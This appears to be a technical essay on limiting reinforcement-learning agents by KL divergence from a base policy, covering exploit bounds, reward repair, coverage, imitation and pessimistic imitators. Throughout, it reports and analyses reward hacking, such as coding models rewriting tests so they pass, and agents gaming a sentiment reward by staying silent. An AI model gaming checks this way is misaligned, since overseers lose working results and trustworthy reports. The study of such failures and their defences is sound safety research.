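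A weaker base policy needs a larger budget, which also leaves more room for exploits. If the true reward's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, raising its mean by k standard deviations takes at least k²/2 nats. A base policy one standard deviation short of acceptable performance therefore needs at least 0.5 nats, and that budget lets an exploit with a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy occur up to 5 per cent of the time. A base policy three standard deviations short needs at least 4.5 nats, which lets the same exploit occur up to 37 per cent of the time.

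How much a limited policy can improve on the base policy depends on the task. In experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues using traffic and glucose simulators, the best limited policies closed about 85 per cent of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, they closed only about a fifth of it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compare new policies with the weak base policy instead of keeping them close to it. Their method, preference-based reward repair, works in rounds. It trains a policy on the proxy reward with no penalty for distance from the base policy, runs both policies, and collects preferences between pairs of episodes, one from each policy. A neural network learns a correction to the proxy from these preferences, and the next round trains on the corrected reward.

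Many corrections would fit the same answers, so the method prefers those that leave the proxy reward unchanged where it already ranked two episodes correctly. Where the proxy was wrong, the method prefers to lower the worse episode's reward rather than raise the better one's. Without these preferences, the correction raised the reward for whatever the base policy did, and the agent learned to copy that policy's mediocre behaviour.

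The team tested the method in the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators and in a harder version of the tomato world, where the base policy had learned to water only some of the tomatoes. They used the true reward to simulate the human judgements, with 361 to 6,241 comparisons per round. In all four tasks, the final policy outperformed the base policy. It also outperformed a policy trained with a penalty on occupancies, even though the team had used the true reward to choose that penalty's form and strength.

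Across nine random seeds, reward repair significantly outperformed four other methods of learning from preferences at some stage of training in every task except traffic. None of the four significantly outperformed reward repair after it received its first comparisons.

Reward repair worked about as well with a randomly initialised base policy, which would be useless as an anchor. But it failed in the tomato world when it started from a random reward function, so it still needs an informative proxy. The repaired reward can also be flawed. In the glucose simulator, training on it for much longer than in the repair rounds eventually made performance worse.

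Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove a guarantee for an idealised version of the method, in which judgements are error-free and reflect how far each episode falls short of optimal behaviour. If two successive rounds produce the same trained policy, that policy's true reward is at least as high as the base policy's. The guarantee does not limit how far the new policy may move from the base policy.

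### A base policy that already exploits the reward

Suppose a base coding model cheats on its tests in 5 per cent of its answers, for example by rewriting the tests so that they always pass. By the rare-event bound, a budget of one nat allows the trained model to cheat in up to 56 per cent of its answers. A budget of three nats allows it to cheat every time, because log(1/0.05) is 3.0.

| Base policy's exploit rate | Highest rate at 0.1 nats | Highest rate at 1 nat | Nats needed for certainty |
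|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 7% | 32% | 5.1 |
| 5% | 17% | 56% | 3.0 |
| 14% | 31% | 77% | 2.0 |
| 23% | 43% | 89% | 1.5 |

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests agents that use tools, and found exploits in about 0.6 per cent of runs by DeepSeek-V3, which was trained mainly with supervised fine-tuning after pretraining. The rate was about 14 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning from the same pretrained model. All of their training after pretraining differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. But if a designer uses a model like R1-Zero as the base policy for another round of training, the divergence starts again at zero even though the model already exploits its tasks.

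The measured rate also depends heavily on the test, so running only one can suggest that a model almost never cheats when it often does on another. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) studied a model trained to follow a set of assigned rules. Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated about 0.5 per cent of the time on coding problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so that only a cheat can pass. The same model cheated 23 per cent of the time on School of Reward Hacks, whose tasks have exploitable grading. Ordinary reinforcement learning on coding tasks that nobody had deliberately made exploitable raised the School of Reward Hacks rate to 30 per cent.

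Fine-tuning can teach a model an exploit that is hard to detect before reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and the program that checks the solution, and let them edit both. When the team trained eight models directly on this task, six never learned to cheat.

The team then kept every solution by OpenAI's o4-mini that passed the check, 15,599 in all, and fine-tuned models on them. About 1.2 per cent were cheats. The fine-tuned models began reinforcement learning with cheating rates near zero, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating on 96 per cent of puzzles. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero after the same fine-tuning, so the effect varies between models.

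The cheating spread beyond the puzzle. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, cheats made up 3 per cent of the Qwen model's passing solutions at the start and 38 per cent after both stages of training. When the team removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, cheating on the puzzle stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78 per cent of the puzzles correctly, more than with any other remedy they tried.

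The rare-event bound gives the worst case. Whether training moves toward it depends partly on how common exploits are compared with correct answers. If a checker gives both the same reward, the best policy under a KL penalty keeps their relative odds from the base policy on each prompt, but those odds may change during training. Moya and colleagues derive how the share of exploits among accepted answers changes when training simply follows the gradient of the checker's reward. One term in their formula always increases this share, and the term grows as the share does. The other can raise or lower the share, depending on how updates that favour correct answers over rejected ones affect exploits.

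In the simplest case, a prompt has one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, and training adjusts a separate score for each. The formula then implies that the hack's share of rewarded answers grows if it is above one half and shrinks if it is below. A model that hacks 5 per cent of the time and answers correctly 20 per cent of the time would move toward correct answers. A model that hacks 5 per cent of the time but answers correctly only 4 per cent of the time would move toward hacks. A real network has no such clean threshold, because all its answers share the same parameters.

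The exploit rate doesn't show how soon exploits will become common during training, either. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) carried out 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes and recorded the first step at which at least half of a model's answers were hacks. Some policies that started with a higher exploit rate took much longer to reach that point than others that started with a lower one. For the same starting policy, the timing also depended on the order of the problems, the number of attempts at each and the learning rate.

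### Good actions that the base policy never tries

If the base policy gives an action zero probability, no KL budget or penalty allows the agent to take it. The extreme case is a hand-written controller that always picks one action in each situation. Every other policy has infinite KL divergence from it, so the agent can't improve at all.

Language models give nearly every text some probability, so the practical question is how often a good answer turns up. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure this by *response coverage*:

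coverage = average over prompts of 1 / policy( best answers | prompt )

Coverage is the average number of attempts a policy needs to produce one of the highest-reward answers, so lower values are better. It depends mostly on the hardest prompts. If a model succeeds half the time on half of the prompts and one time in 1,000 on the rest, its average success rate is about 25 per cent but its coverage is 501.

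Coverage also indicates how large a KL budget has to be. Giving only the best answers takes an average of log(1/their base probability) nats, which is never more than the logarithm of the coverage. With a coverage of 6, a budget of 1.8 nats is enough. In the example with two kinds of prompt, giving only the best answers takes 3.8 nats on average, almost all of it on the hard prompts.

Experiments support the idea that reinforcement learning depends on coverage. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reports that trained models outperform their base models when each gets a few attempts, but the base models often catch up when they get many. This suggests that training mostly turns rare successes into reliable ones. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested the role of coverage more directly, using a difficult competition problem. A 7-billion-parameter model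 that was fine-tuned on the correct derivation before reinforcement learning reached about 85 per cent accuracy on the problem, while the same model without fine-tuning stalled near 10 per cent.

A base policy that starts with good coverage can still lose that coverage during training. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.17, a slightly worse one has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.7, and the rest have a reward of 0. The mean reward is then 0.8. Simple gradient training changes each answer's score at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the mean. The rate is 0.034 for the best answer and 0.07 for the slightly worse one. Because the slightly worse answer's score rises faster, the best answer becomes slightly less likely even though the mean reward rises.

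Huang and colleagues construct a task where this loss becomes extreme. The base policy's coverage is at most 6, yet the best answer's probability becomes exponentially small before training gets close to the highest possible reward. Training then stalls because it rarely reinforces that answer. This happens even with exact gradients and at every strength of KL penalty. A penalty strong enough to preserve coverage keeps the policy far from the best reward, while one weak enough to permit that reward has little effect until most of the coverage is gone. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by repeatedly moving the base policy, which also removes the fixed limit on how far the policy can move in total.

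"Best" in these results means best according to the reward used in training. If that reward overrates exploits, good coverage may just mean that the base policy often produces them. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) also notes that best-of-n needs good coverage to succeed, but that nobody yet knows the minimal conditions for reinforcement learning to succeed.

A designer who wants the agent to use a rare strategy can train the base policy on examples of it instead of enlarging the budget. If the examples raise the strategy's probability under the base policy from one in a million to one in 100, using it every time takes 4.6 nats instead of 13.8. The smaller budget also limits how much other rare behaviour can increase, provided the examples contain no exploits.

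### Confidence in situations without data

Robots often learn a base policy by imitating expert demonstrations. Typically, a neural network outputs a mean action and a variance for each situation, and the policy draws its action from the corresponding normal distribution. The variance should be large in unfamiliar situations, where the demonstrations don't show what the expert would do. But Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that it was small near the demonstrations and collapsed to almost zero elsewhere. Training only fits the network to the demonstrations, so nothing keeps the variance high away from them.

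For normal distributions, the KL divergence of the new policy from the base policy is

log( sd_base / sd_new ) + ( sd_new² + (mean_new − mean_base)² ) / ( 2 × sd_base² ) − 1/2

If the two standard deviations are equal and the means differ by 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.5 nats at a standard deviation of 0.1, 50 nats at 0.01, and 5,000 nats at 0.001. The slope of the penalty with respect to the action grows just as fast, from 10 to 1,000 to 100,000 times beta. The penalty for deviating is therefore largest where the base policy's choice of action is a guess, and the steep slopes make training unstable.

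To isolate the effect of variance, Rudner and colleagues took a base policy whose mean actions achieved 60 per cent of the best possible performance, and gave it a constant variance of 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance fell, the KL penalty and its gradients exploded, and the learned policies performed worse or collapsed. Still smaller variances produced numbers too large for the computer to represent.

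Their remedy is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts an action from the most similar demonstrations. Its variance rises as the situation becomes less like the demonstrations. When a simulated robot hand had to open a door, training with this base policy reached a stable 90 per cent success rate within 100,000 steps of experience, a quarter of what a leading earlier method needed. On a running task, one demonstration worked as well as fifteen. The Gaussian process takes more computing time, about 47 seconds per round of training with 15,000 data points, compared with 12 for a neural network.

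The improvement came from the variance, not from better predictions of the mean. In another test on the door task, every base policy used the Gaussian process's mean actions, which alone succeeded about 80 per cent of the time. With the Gaussian process's variance, training raised success to nearly 100 per cent. With variances from neural networks, including ensembles, success never exceeded about 20 per cent and eventually declined.

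An entropy bonus, which rewards the base policy for spreading out its actions, helps only in part. The bonus is usually calculated only at situations in the demonstrations, so it raises the variance there and affects other situations only indirectly. Rudner and colleagues found that the variance still dropped in situations far from the data, except in scattered regions where it was high. Setting a minimum variance stops the penalty from exploding, but the penalty still pulls the agent toward the base policy's poor guesses in unfamiliar situations. The neural networks in their experiments already had a minimum variance of about 0.01.

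Fixing the variance makes learning easier, but it also weakens the KL limit in unfamiliar situations. If the base policy's standard deviation there is 1, the same shift of 0.1 in the mean action adds only 0.005 nats. An agent with a flawed proxy reward could seek out such situations and do almost anything in them, a concern that Cohen and colleagues raise about Bayesian imitators. Rudner and colleagues measured how well agents learned a task but did not measure how well the limit contained an error in the reward. A designer who needs that containment may have to restrict which situations the agent can enter, for example with a limit on occupancies.

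### What to measure before training

A designer can take most of these measurements by sampling from the candidate base policy.

| Measurement | How to take it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to acceptable performance | Have experts rate a few hundred outputs. Divide the shortfall in mean true reward by the standard deviation, square the result and halve it to get the minimum number of nats. | The minimum is larger than the budget that tolerable risk allows. |
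| Exploit rate | Run several different tests that offer a chance to cheat, and check the true result of each. | The rare-event bound gives an unacceptable rate at the planned budget. |
| Hacked share of accepted answers | Audit a random sample of answers that the proxy accepts, grouped by type of prompt. | Hacks are nearly as common as correct answers in some group. |
| Quality of the fine-tuning data | Check whether the examples are truly correct, not just whether they pass the proxy's test. | Any of the examples are exploits. |
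| Coverage | Count the prompts on which at least one of K attempts is truly correct. | Many prompts have no correct attempt. |
| Confidence in unfamiliar situations | Compare the variance of actions near the demonstrations with the variance far from them. | The variance shrinks away from the demonstrations. |

Measuring the exploit rate requires a large sample. If 300 answers contain no exploit, the real rate could still be as high as 1 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level, and training that moves the policy one nat of KL divergence from the base could raise that to 36 per cent. For coverage, *TailSFT* (2026) recommends a K close to the number of attempts per prompt during training, so that the result shows how often training will have a successful attempt to learn from.

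Short trial runs on a smaller model can help predict how quickly exploits will spread. Deng and colleagues fitted a simple simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when exploits would appear in half of a 4-billion-parameter model's answers. The typical error was 11 per cent, lower than when they predicted from five real runs of the larger model. They then used the simulator to choose an order for the training problems, which let training continue almost twice as long before exploits took over. The method requires a detector for the exploits, so it can't predict ones that nobody has thought of.

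## When the base policy is a learned imitation of trusted people

Many base policies imitate people. A language model learns to predict text that people wrote, and a robot's controller learns to reproduce demonstrations. A designer who trusts those people limits the agent's KL divergence from the base policy, hoping to keep the agent close to the people too. Cohen and colleagues argue that this can fail for a sufficiently capable agent, even if the imitator makes the best possible use of its data. A careful imitator gives some probability to behaviour that the people would never show, because the data can't rule it out, and an agent that seeks reward can build its whole policy around that behaviour.

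### Close to the imitator, far from the people

KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that two towns near a third must be near each other. The earlier example of the deleted files showed this, and better imitation doesn't fix it. Suppose the trusted coin never lands heads and the imitator's coin lands heads with probability e/2, for any positive e up to 1. Then KL(trusted || imitator) is −log(1 − e/2), which is less than e. But if a new policy copies the imitator, KL(new || trusted) is infinite, however small e is.

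Splitting the logarithm of the probability ratio in two shows where the extra divergence comes from:

KL(new || trusted) = KL(new || base) + average over the new policy's outputs of log( base(x) / trusted(x) )

A KL budget limits only the first term. The second term measures how much the imitator overestimates the probability that trusted people would do what the agent does. Imitation training does little to reduce this overestimate because it controls only KL(trusted || base).

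Suppose trusted people take an action once in a billion times and the base policy, which imitates them, takes it once in a thousand. This error adds only about 0.001 nats to KL(trusted || base). An agent that always takes the action has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the base policy and 20.7 nats from the trusted people.

### An imitator that considers every program

Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that uses *Solomonoff induction*, a form of Bayesian prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that output probabilities for the next symbol. An n-bit program starts with weight 2^−n. After each observation, the method multiplies every program's weight by the probability the program assigned to that observation, then renormalises. Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions.

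The *description length* of something is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have a short description, while a million random digits do not.

By the usual standard, this imitator learns very well. If a program of n bits describes the people's policy exactly, the weighted average gives every sequence of actions at least 2^−n times the probability that the program does. KL(trusted || base) is therefore at most 0.69 × n nats over any length of time, and the average error per step shrinks toward zero. But a bound on KL in this direction doesn't constrain the agent.

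A version with only two programs shows how an agent can exploit the imitator. Suppose the task is to answer customers' emails. Program A, which describes the people correctly, sends an empty reply one time in 1,000. Program B behaves like A until 2030 and then sends only empty replies. B is 20 bits longer, so it starts with about a millionth of A's weight. Both programs give the same probabilities to every email sent before 2030, so even a billion examples from that period leave the ratio unchanged. In 2030, an agent starts sending only empty replies.

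| Empty reply | Probability under the imitator | KL cost measured from the imitator (nats) | KL cost measured from the people (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.001 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Second | 0.002 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.7 | 6.9 |
| Fourth | 0.999 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| First hundred together | – | 13.8 | 691 |

The penalty falls because the imitator treats the agent's actions as if people had chosen them. After two empty replies, B is as plausible as A, and after three it is a thousand times more plausible. The agent can then stay silent forever with almost no further penalty.

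### The theorem

The main theorem extends this example to any proxy reward. It concerns an *unprecedented event*, a condition that a program can check and that has never held before. Once such an event occurs, the agent can come as close as it likes to the highest expected proxy reward available, with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most

0.69 × ( bits to describe the reward + bits to describe the event + bits to describe one number + a constant ) nats

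The constant depends on the programming language but not on the reward, the event or the amount of data. The bound covers the rest of the agent's life, for any observations it might receive. (The factor of 0.69 converts bits to nats and follows from the proof. The theorem in the 2024 preprint divides by log 2 instead of multiplying by it, which gives 1.44 nats per bit. That bound is also true, but about twice as loose as necessary.)

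The proof uses the same construction as program B:

1. Take any program in the mixture and write a longer one that behaves identically until the event and then follows a policy that is nearly optimal for the proxy reward. The extra length is the number of bits in the formula, which we can call n.
2. Because the new program is at most n bits longer, its starting weight is at least 2^−n times the original's.
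3. The event has never happened, so both programs have given the same probabilities to everything so far. Their relative weights haven't changed.
4. Doing this for every program in the mixture gives a set of switching programs with a combined weight of at least 2^−n. After the event, they all follow the same near-optimal policy.
5. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−n times the probability that this policy gives it. The logarithm of the ratio is at most 0.69 × n, and so is its average, the KL divergence.

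The formula's one number, the target reward multiplied by the probability of the history so far, determines when the program stops searching for a better policy. The target can be slightly below the maximum, so the number can be round. For a history with a probability of about 2^−(one trillion), a few dozen bits specify the number's order of magnitude, and about seven more bring the target within one per cent of the maximum.

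If the total is 200 bits, the agent needs at most 139 nats to pursue the proxy reward for the rest of its life. A budget of 20 nats for its whole life could still prevent this. But if the designer allows 0.05 nats per token, the budget reaches 139 nats after about 2,800 tokens. A KL penalty has a similar weakness. With beta at 1, the switch incurs a one-time penalty of at most 139 units of reward, and an agent that gains an extra 0.01 per step recovers that within 13,900 steps.

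### Why more data barely helps

Adding data from before the event doesn't change the relative weights of the original and switching programs, because both predict that data equally well. The amount of data affects the bound only through the one number, whose description grows very slowly as data is added. Examples of what people do after the event would help, but then the event would no longer be unprecedented.

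More data leaves fewer events unprecedented, but Cohen and colleagues prove that simple new events never run out. The description length of the simplest one still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. Their example is reaching a particular time step, which is always new, and some steps, such as the trillionth, have very short descriptions. The next such step may be far away, so the result doesn't guarantee a simple new event while the agent is in use.

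If the proxy reward doesn't require urgent action, the agent can imitate the base policy exactly until an event occurs. This uses none of its budget, so the full budget is still available when it stops imitating.

The danger here comes from adding a search for reward to the imitator, which can make an unlikely possibility the agent's normal behaviour. The theorem doesn't show that the imitator is dangerous by itself. In the email example, an imitator acting alone in 2030 would have a one-in-a-million chance of following program B. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six arguments that an advanced system trained only to imitate humans would risk causing human extinction.

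### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a language model. The base policy was Mixtral 8x7B, a model trained to predict text. The agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1, with higher rewards for more positive replies. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

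An empty student reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Because every reply earned a reward, the agent could gain by fitting more replies into the transcript. For example, if a friendly exchange took 40 tokens and earned 0.9, 256 tokens of friendly exchanges would earn about 5.8. If a silent exchange took 10 tokens, 256 tokens of silent exchanges would earn about 12.8.

The team trained the agent with PPO under a hard KL budget for the whole episode. The budget rose from zero to its final size during the first half of training. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it got much less reward than the others.

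With a budget of 20 nats, the agents learned to say nothing, and the student then stayed silent too. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty replies. Later ones added little because they continued the pattern in the transcript. The agents also switched from double to single spacing to make room for more replies, and this too added to the divergence only once. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the agents to change the spacing or make silence certain. They still used nearly all of it to make silence more likely, with moderate success.

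GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. The margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Which it judged better | Which it judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat agents | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat agents | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agents, 82.3% | 10-nat agents, 85.7% |

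The team also trained the agents further on 512-token episodes with the same total budgets, which halved the divergence allowed per token. The 10-nat agents gave empty replies about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often. A budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens allows the same divergence per token as 10 nats over 256, but it led to more empty replies. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise designers to consider total divergence rather than divergence per token.

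They also argue that the agents moved further from real people than from Mixtral. An agent 10 nats from real conversations could always do something that happens in only about one in 22,000 of them. They doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing to a student who says things like "I didn't want to bother you." This is a guess about the data, not a measurement. The argument is also less precise for the 10-nat agents, because they were silent only some of the time.

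### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment confirms that reinforcement learning can steer an imitator into a simple pattern and keep it there without moving far from the base policy. Cohen and colleagues say they did not verify another step in their argument, namely that near-optimal policies have short descriptions because they are near-optimal. Silence is probably close to optimal for this reward, but it would be simple under any reward. They also considered both the base model and the training too weak to test the theorem directly.

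The fact that continued silence uses little of the divergence budget also doesn't prove that the imitator is wrong. A real teacher who has ignored five messages will probably ignore the sixth, so a perfect imitator would also assign a high probability to a sixth empty reply. If the imitator is wrong, the error is in how little of the budget the agent needs to start the pattern, and measuring that requires knowing how often real teachers start it. Without knowing this, we can't rule out ordinary overoptimisation, in which the reward is flawed and the budget would have been too large even with a perfect imitator.

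A designer with access to the training data could check this by counting. If 66,000 recorded conversations include no persistently silent teacher, the real rate of persistent silence is below one in 22,000 with 95 per cent confidence. An agent that is persistently silent in 90 per cent of its conversations must then diverge from the people in the data by at least 8.7 nats. If its measured divergence from the imitator is much smaller, the imitator must be overestimating how often people stay persistently silent.

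### Whether the theorem applies to real models

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, which averages over infinitely many programs. Cohen and colleagues defend it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. They argue that if such reasoning leaves this gap, designers should be wary of the same gap in learning systems as those systems become more careful and open-minded.

The switching programs in the proof are less realistic because, after the event, they search for a near-optimal policy with no limit on computing time. A neural network performs a fixed amount of computation per token, so it can't represent such a search. It can represent simple habits, such as silence or repetition, and the experiment shows that an agent can exploit these. How much reward these habits earn depends on the task.

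Describing the reward could also take far more than a few hundred bits. If the reward comes from a neural network that fills a gigabyte and has no shorter description, the bound is about 5.5 billion nats, more than any realistic budget. A short description is possible if the agent receives its reward as part of its observations, because "add up the reward signals" is a short program. The bound is only an upper limit, so even with a complicated reward model, a simple behaviour that scores well may require very little divergence from the base policy.

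It is also unclear whether training would find these policies. The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suggests that modern reinforcement learning favours unsurprising actions because it makes small updates toward behaviour that has already succeeded. On this view, a model is unlikely to switch suddenly to an extreme or complicated plan unless similar strategies have worked before. However, the teacher agents learned to stay silent through ordinary PPO. A reply to the post argues that the KL term mainly keeps sentences natural and barely restricts long-term plans. A model could still write fluent paragraphs that lead to exploiting its reward.

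Readers of Cohen and colleagues' paper have also questioned whether imitation is the weak point. An agent with enough data to predict reward in a new situation may also have enough to predict normal behaviour there. But predictions of reward often carry over to new situations better than predictions of behaviour do. Curing malaria would be a success even if the steps toward it were unlike anything people had done before. In such cases the agent can recognise a high reward while the imitator remains unsure what people would do, which is the combination the theorem relies on.

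Readers have also suggested comparing behaviour with the base policy at several scales, from individual tokens to a summary of the whole text. A summary such as "the teacher never answers" looks much stranger than any single empty line. The KL divergence between summaries can't exceed the divergence between full transcripts, so applying the same limit to summaries of the imitator's output would add nothing. The check would need a tighter limit or a better estimate of how often people's own transcripts fit each summary, and no one has yet shown that it works.

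### A pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator's weighted average with the lowest probability that any plausible program gives to an action. They take this imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. To decide which programs are plausible, it ranks them by their current weight. It keeps a program if its weight is at least alpha times the combined weight of that program and all those ranked above it, where alpha is a small number that the designer chooses. (It is unrelated to the order of a Rényi divergence.)

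The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one because the programs disagree. With the remaining probability, the imitator asks a person to choose the action.

If the program that describes the trusted people is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than they do. The second term in the earlier formula, the average of log(base/trusted), then can't be positive. It follows that

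KL(new || trusted) ≤ KL(new || pessimistic imitator)

Limiting the agent to b nats from the pessimistic imitator therefore also keeps it within b nats of the people. If the people would never take an action, the imitator gives it zero probability, and no finite budget allows it. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

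In the email example, suppose alpha is small enough to keep both programs. After 2030, program A gives an empty reply a probability of 0.001 and program B gives it 1, so the imitator uses the lower value, 0.001. Program B gives ordinary replies zero probability, so the imitator can't send those, and it asks for help the remaining 99.9 per cent of the time. An ordinary reply from a person rules out program B, and the imitator can then send ordinary replies again. In Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's design, the weights change only when a person has chosen the action, so an agent can't make program B more plausible by sending empty replies itself.

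The guarantee weakens as the KL budget grows. By the rare-event bound, a budget of even one nat lets the agent make the trusted people's rare mistakes far more often than they do.

### How often it asks for help

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator asks for help less and less often. If we cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the cubes over an unlimited future, the expected total is finite. The imitator could still ask infinitely many times. For example, if the probability fell as one divided by the square root of the number of steps, the imitator would make about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first 100 million.

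A test of the imitator simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star, and the agent chooses them at random with probabilities that suit the client. A client leaves after seeing strong evidence that the probabilities are wrong. The imitator considered about half a million possible versions of the agent, with alpha set to 10^−14.

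In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. Clients wanted a recommendation in about three-eighths of the steps, so the person handled only about 4 per cent of those steps. At step 1,000 of one run, the real agent would have chosen a certain combination of features for one client 22 per cent of the time. The imitator used 11 per cent, the lowest probability among the plausible versions.

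The theoretical limit is far weaker than this result. With equal starting weights, it allows the sum of cubed probabilities in this simulation to reach about 2 × 10^50. The actual sum can't have been much above 487 on average, because cubing a probability never makes it larger. The limit is so large because it grows with the inverse cube of alpha, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda don't know whether a tighter one is possible.

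Alpha also has to be small enough that the correct program is unlikely to be dropped. The probability of ever dropping it is at most alpha divided by its starting weight, so keeping the risk to 1 per cent means setting alpha to a hundredth of that weight. If describing a person takes a billion bits, the starting weight is 2^−1,000,000,000, and the theoretical limit on requests becomes meaningless. Training on many examples first could raise the correct program's weight considerably, but designers would still have to estimate that weight, and the paper offers no general method for doing so.

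The theorems also assume that one of the programs describes the people exactly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda consider this unrealistic in many settings. They think an approximate program would plausibly be enough if it also gives bad events a low probability, but they haven't proved this.

Nobody has a practical version of this imitator for language models. A designer could train several models and take the lowest probability among them, which Cohen and colleagues see as a possible step in the right direction. They are reluctant to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities. Several networks trained on the same text may share the same mistake, and then even the lowest probability would be too high. Even a perfect version would limit what an agent can achieve, because the budget keeps it from acting in ways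 very unlike a person's.

### Related methods

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a method that designers can run with existing models. It combines k models and is meant to keep risk comparable to that of the safest s of them, without knowing which those are. In each round, it samples an output from a randomly chosen model and calculates the probability each model assigns to that output. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the average of all k. If it has accepted nothing after a set number of rounds, it abstains.

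Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If they give an ordinary answer probabilities of 0.02, 0.015 and 0.025, the method accepts it 87.5 per cent of the time. If one faulty model gives a harmful answer a probability of 0.02 and the other two each give it 0.0001, the method accepts it only 1.5 per cent of the time. With s = 1 and a single round, the method applies the pessimistic imitator's rule to a fixed list of models. It produces each output with exactly the lowest probability that any model gives it and otherwise abstains.

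More rounds reduce abstention but increase the risk. Long texts are also likely to be difficult because small disagreements about each token multiply. If one model's probability for each token is 2 per cent lower than the others', its probability for a 500-token answer is about 1/24,000 of theirs. With s = 1, the method would then almost always abstain, even if the models differed only in style.

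Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, replace the limit on distance from an imitator with a trusted mentor, either a person or another policy, that takes control in unfamiliar situations. The agent's real rewards always lie between 0 and 1, but its model of the world also allows a very bad reward of −L. So after a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying something new.

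The safety proof turns the switching programs into a safeguard. For every program that predicts good rewards, there is a slightly longer one that predicts the same rewards until an unprecedented event and −L forever after. Both fit the past data equally well, so the agent has to give the second some probability when the event occurs. If L is large enough, this lowers the agent's expected reward below a threshold of −1, and the mentor takes over. The agent also avoids actions that would cause such an event, because their expected reward would be below the threshold too.

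Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent will never be the first to cause a given event if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the event's description length in bits and C is a constant. If K + C is 50, L must be about 10^15. The expected number of times the agent hands over control for safety is also limited, but this limit grows in proportion to L. Protection against more complicated events therefore weakens the guarantee that the agent will usually act on its own.

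The mentor also takes control at random times, so that the agent can learn strategies it would not have tried. Over time, the agent performs about as well as its best mentor, or better, at almost every step. The random periods become rarer only slowly. If the agent discounts rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step, the mentor still has control about 70 per cent of the time around the millionth step, and about a quarter of the time around the billionth, under the schedule in the proof.

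This agent isn't computable either. It also treats good and bad new events alike, so it can't be the first to bring about a simple outcome that its mentors are unable to reach, even if that outcome is desirable. And it might build a successor without the same restrictions, and a mentor who later takes control of the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

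## Enforcing the limit in training and noticing when it fails

After choosing a base policy, a distance measure and a budget, a designer still has to keep the policy within the limit during training. Most training programs subtract a KL penalty with a fixed coefficient from the reward. This is easy to implement, but the policy can still exceed the limit if an exploit's reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

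### A penalty, a controller or a hard cap

Cohen and colleagues tried a fixed penalty per token before they switched to a budget. When their agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter. When they raised the penalty coefficient beta enough to stop this, the agent never began to learn.

Under the tilting formula, a penalty strong enough to suppress an exploit can also nearly stop useful learning. Suppose an exploit has a base probability of one in a million and scores 50 points more than ordinary answers. At a beta of 1, the best policy produces it practically every time. Keeping it below 1 per cent takes a beta of about 5.4, but then scoring one point higher than another answer raises an answer's relative odds by only 20 per cent.

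Ziegler and colleagues' controller, which adjusts beta to keep the divergence near a target, would eventually raise beta to 5.4. But at 2 per cent per update, getting there from 0.5 would take about 120 updates, and the policy can be far beyond its target in the meantime. A beta that keeps climbing is a useful warning, because it suggests that the policy has found something with a rapidly growing reward.

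Cohen and colleagues instead built a network that takes the budget as an input. For each token, it does the following:

1. It adjusts the base model's token probabilities to produce a proposal.
2. A separate output sets the fraction of the remaining budget to use on this token. At the start of training the fraction is 1/16, or 1.25 nats out of 20.
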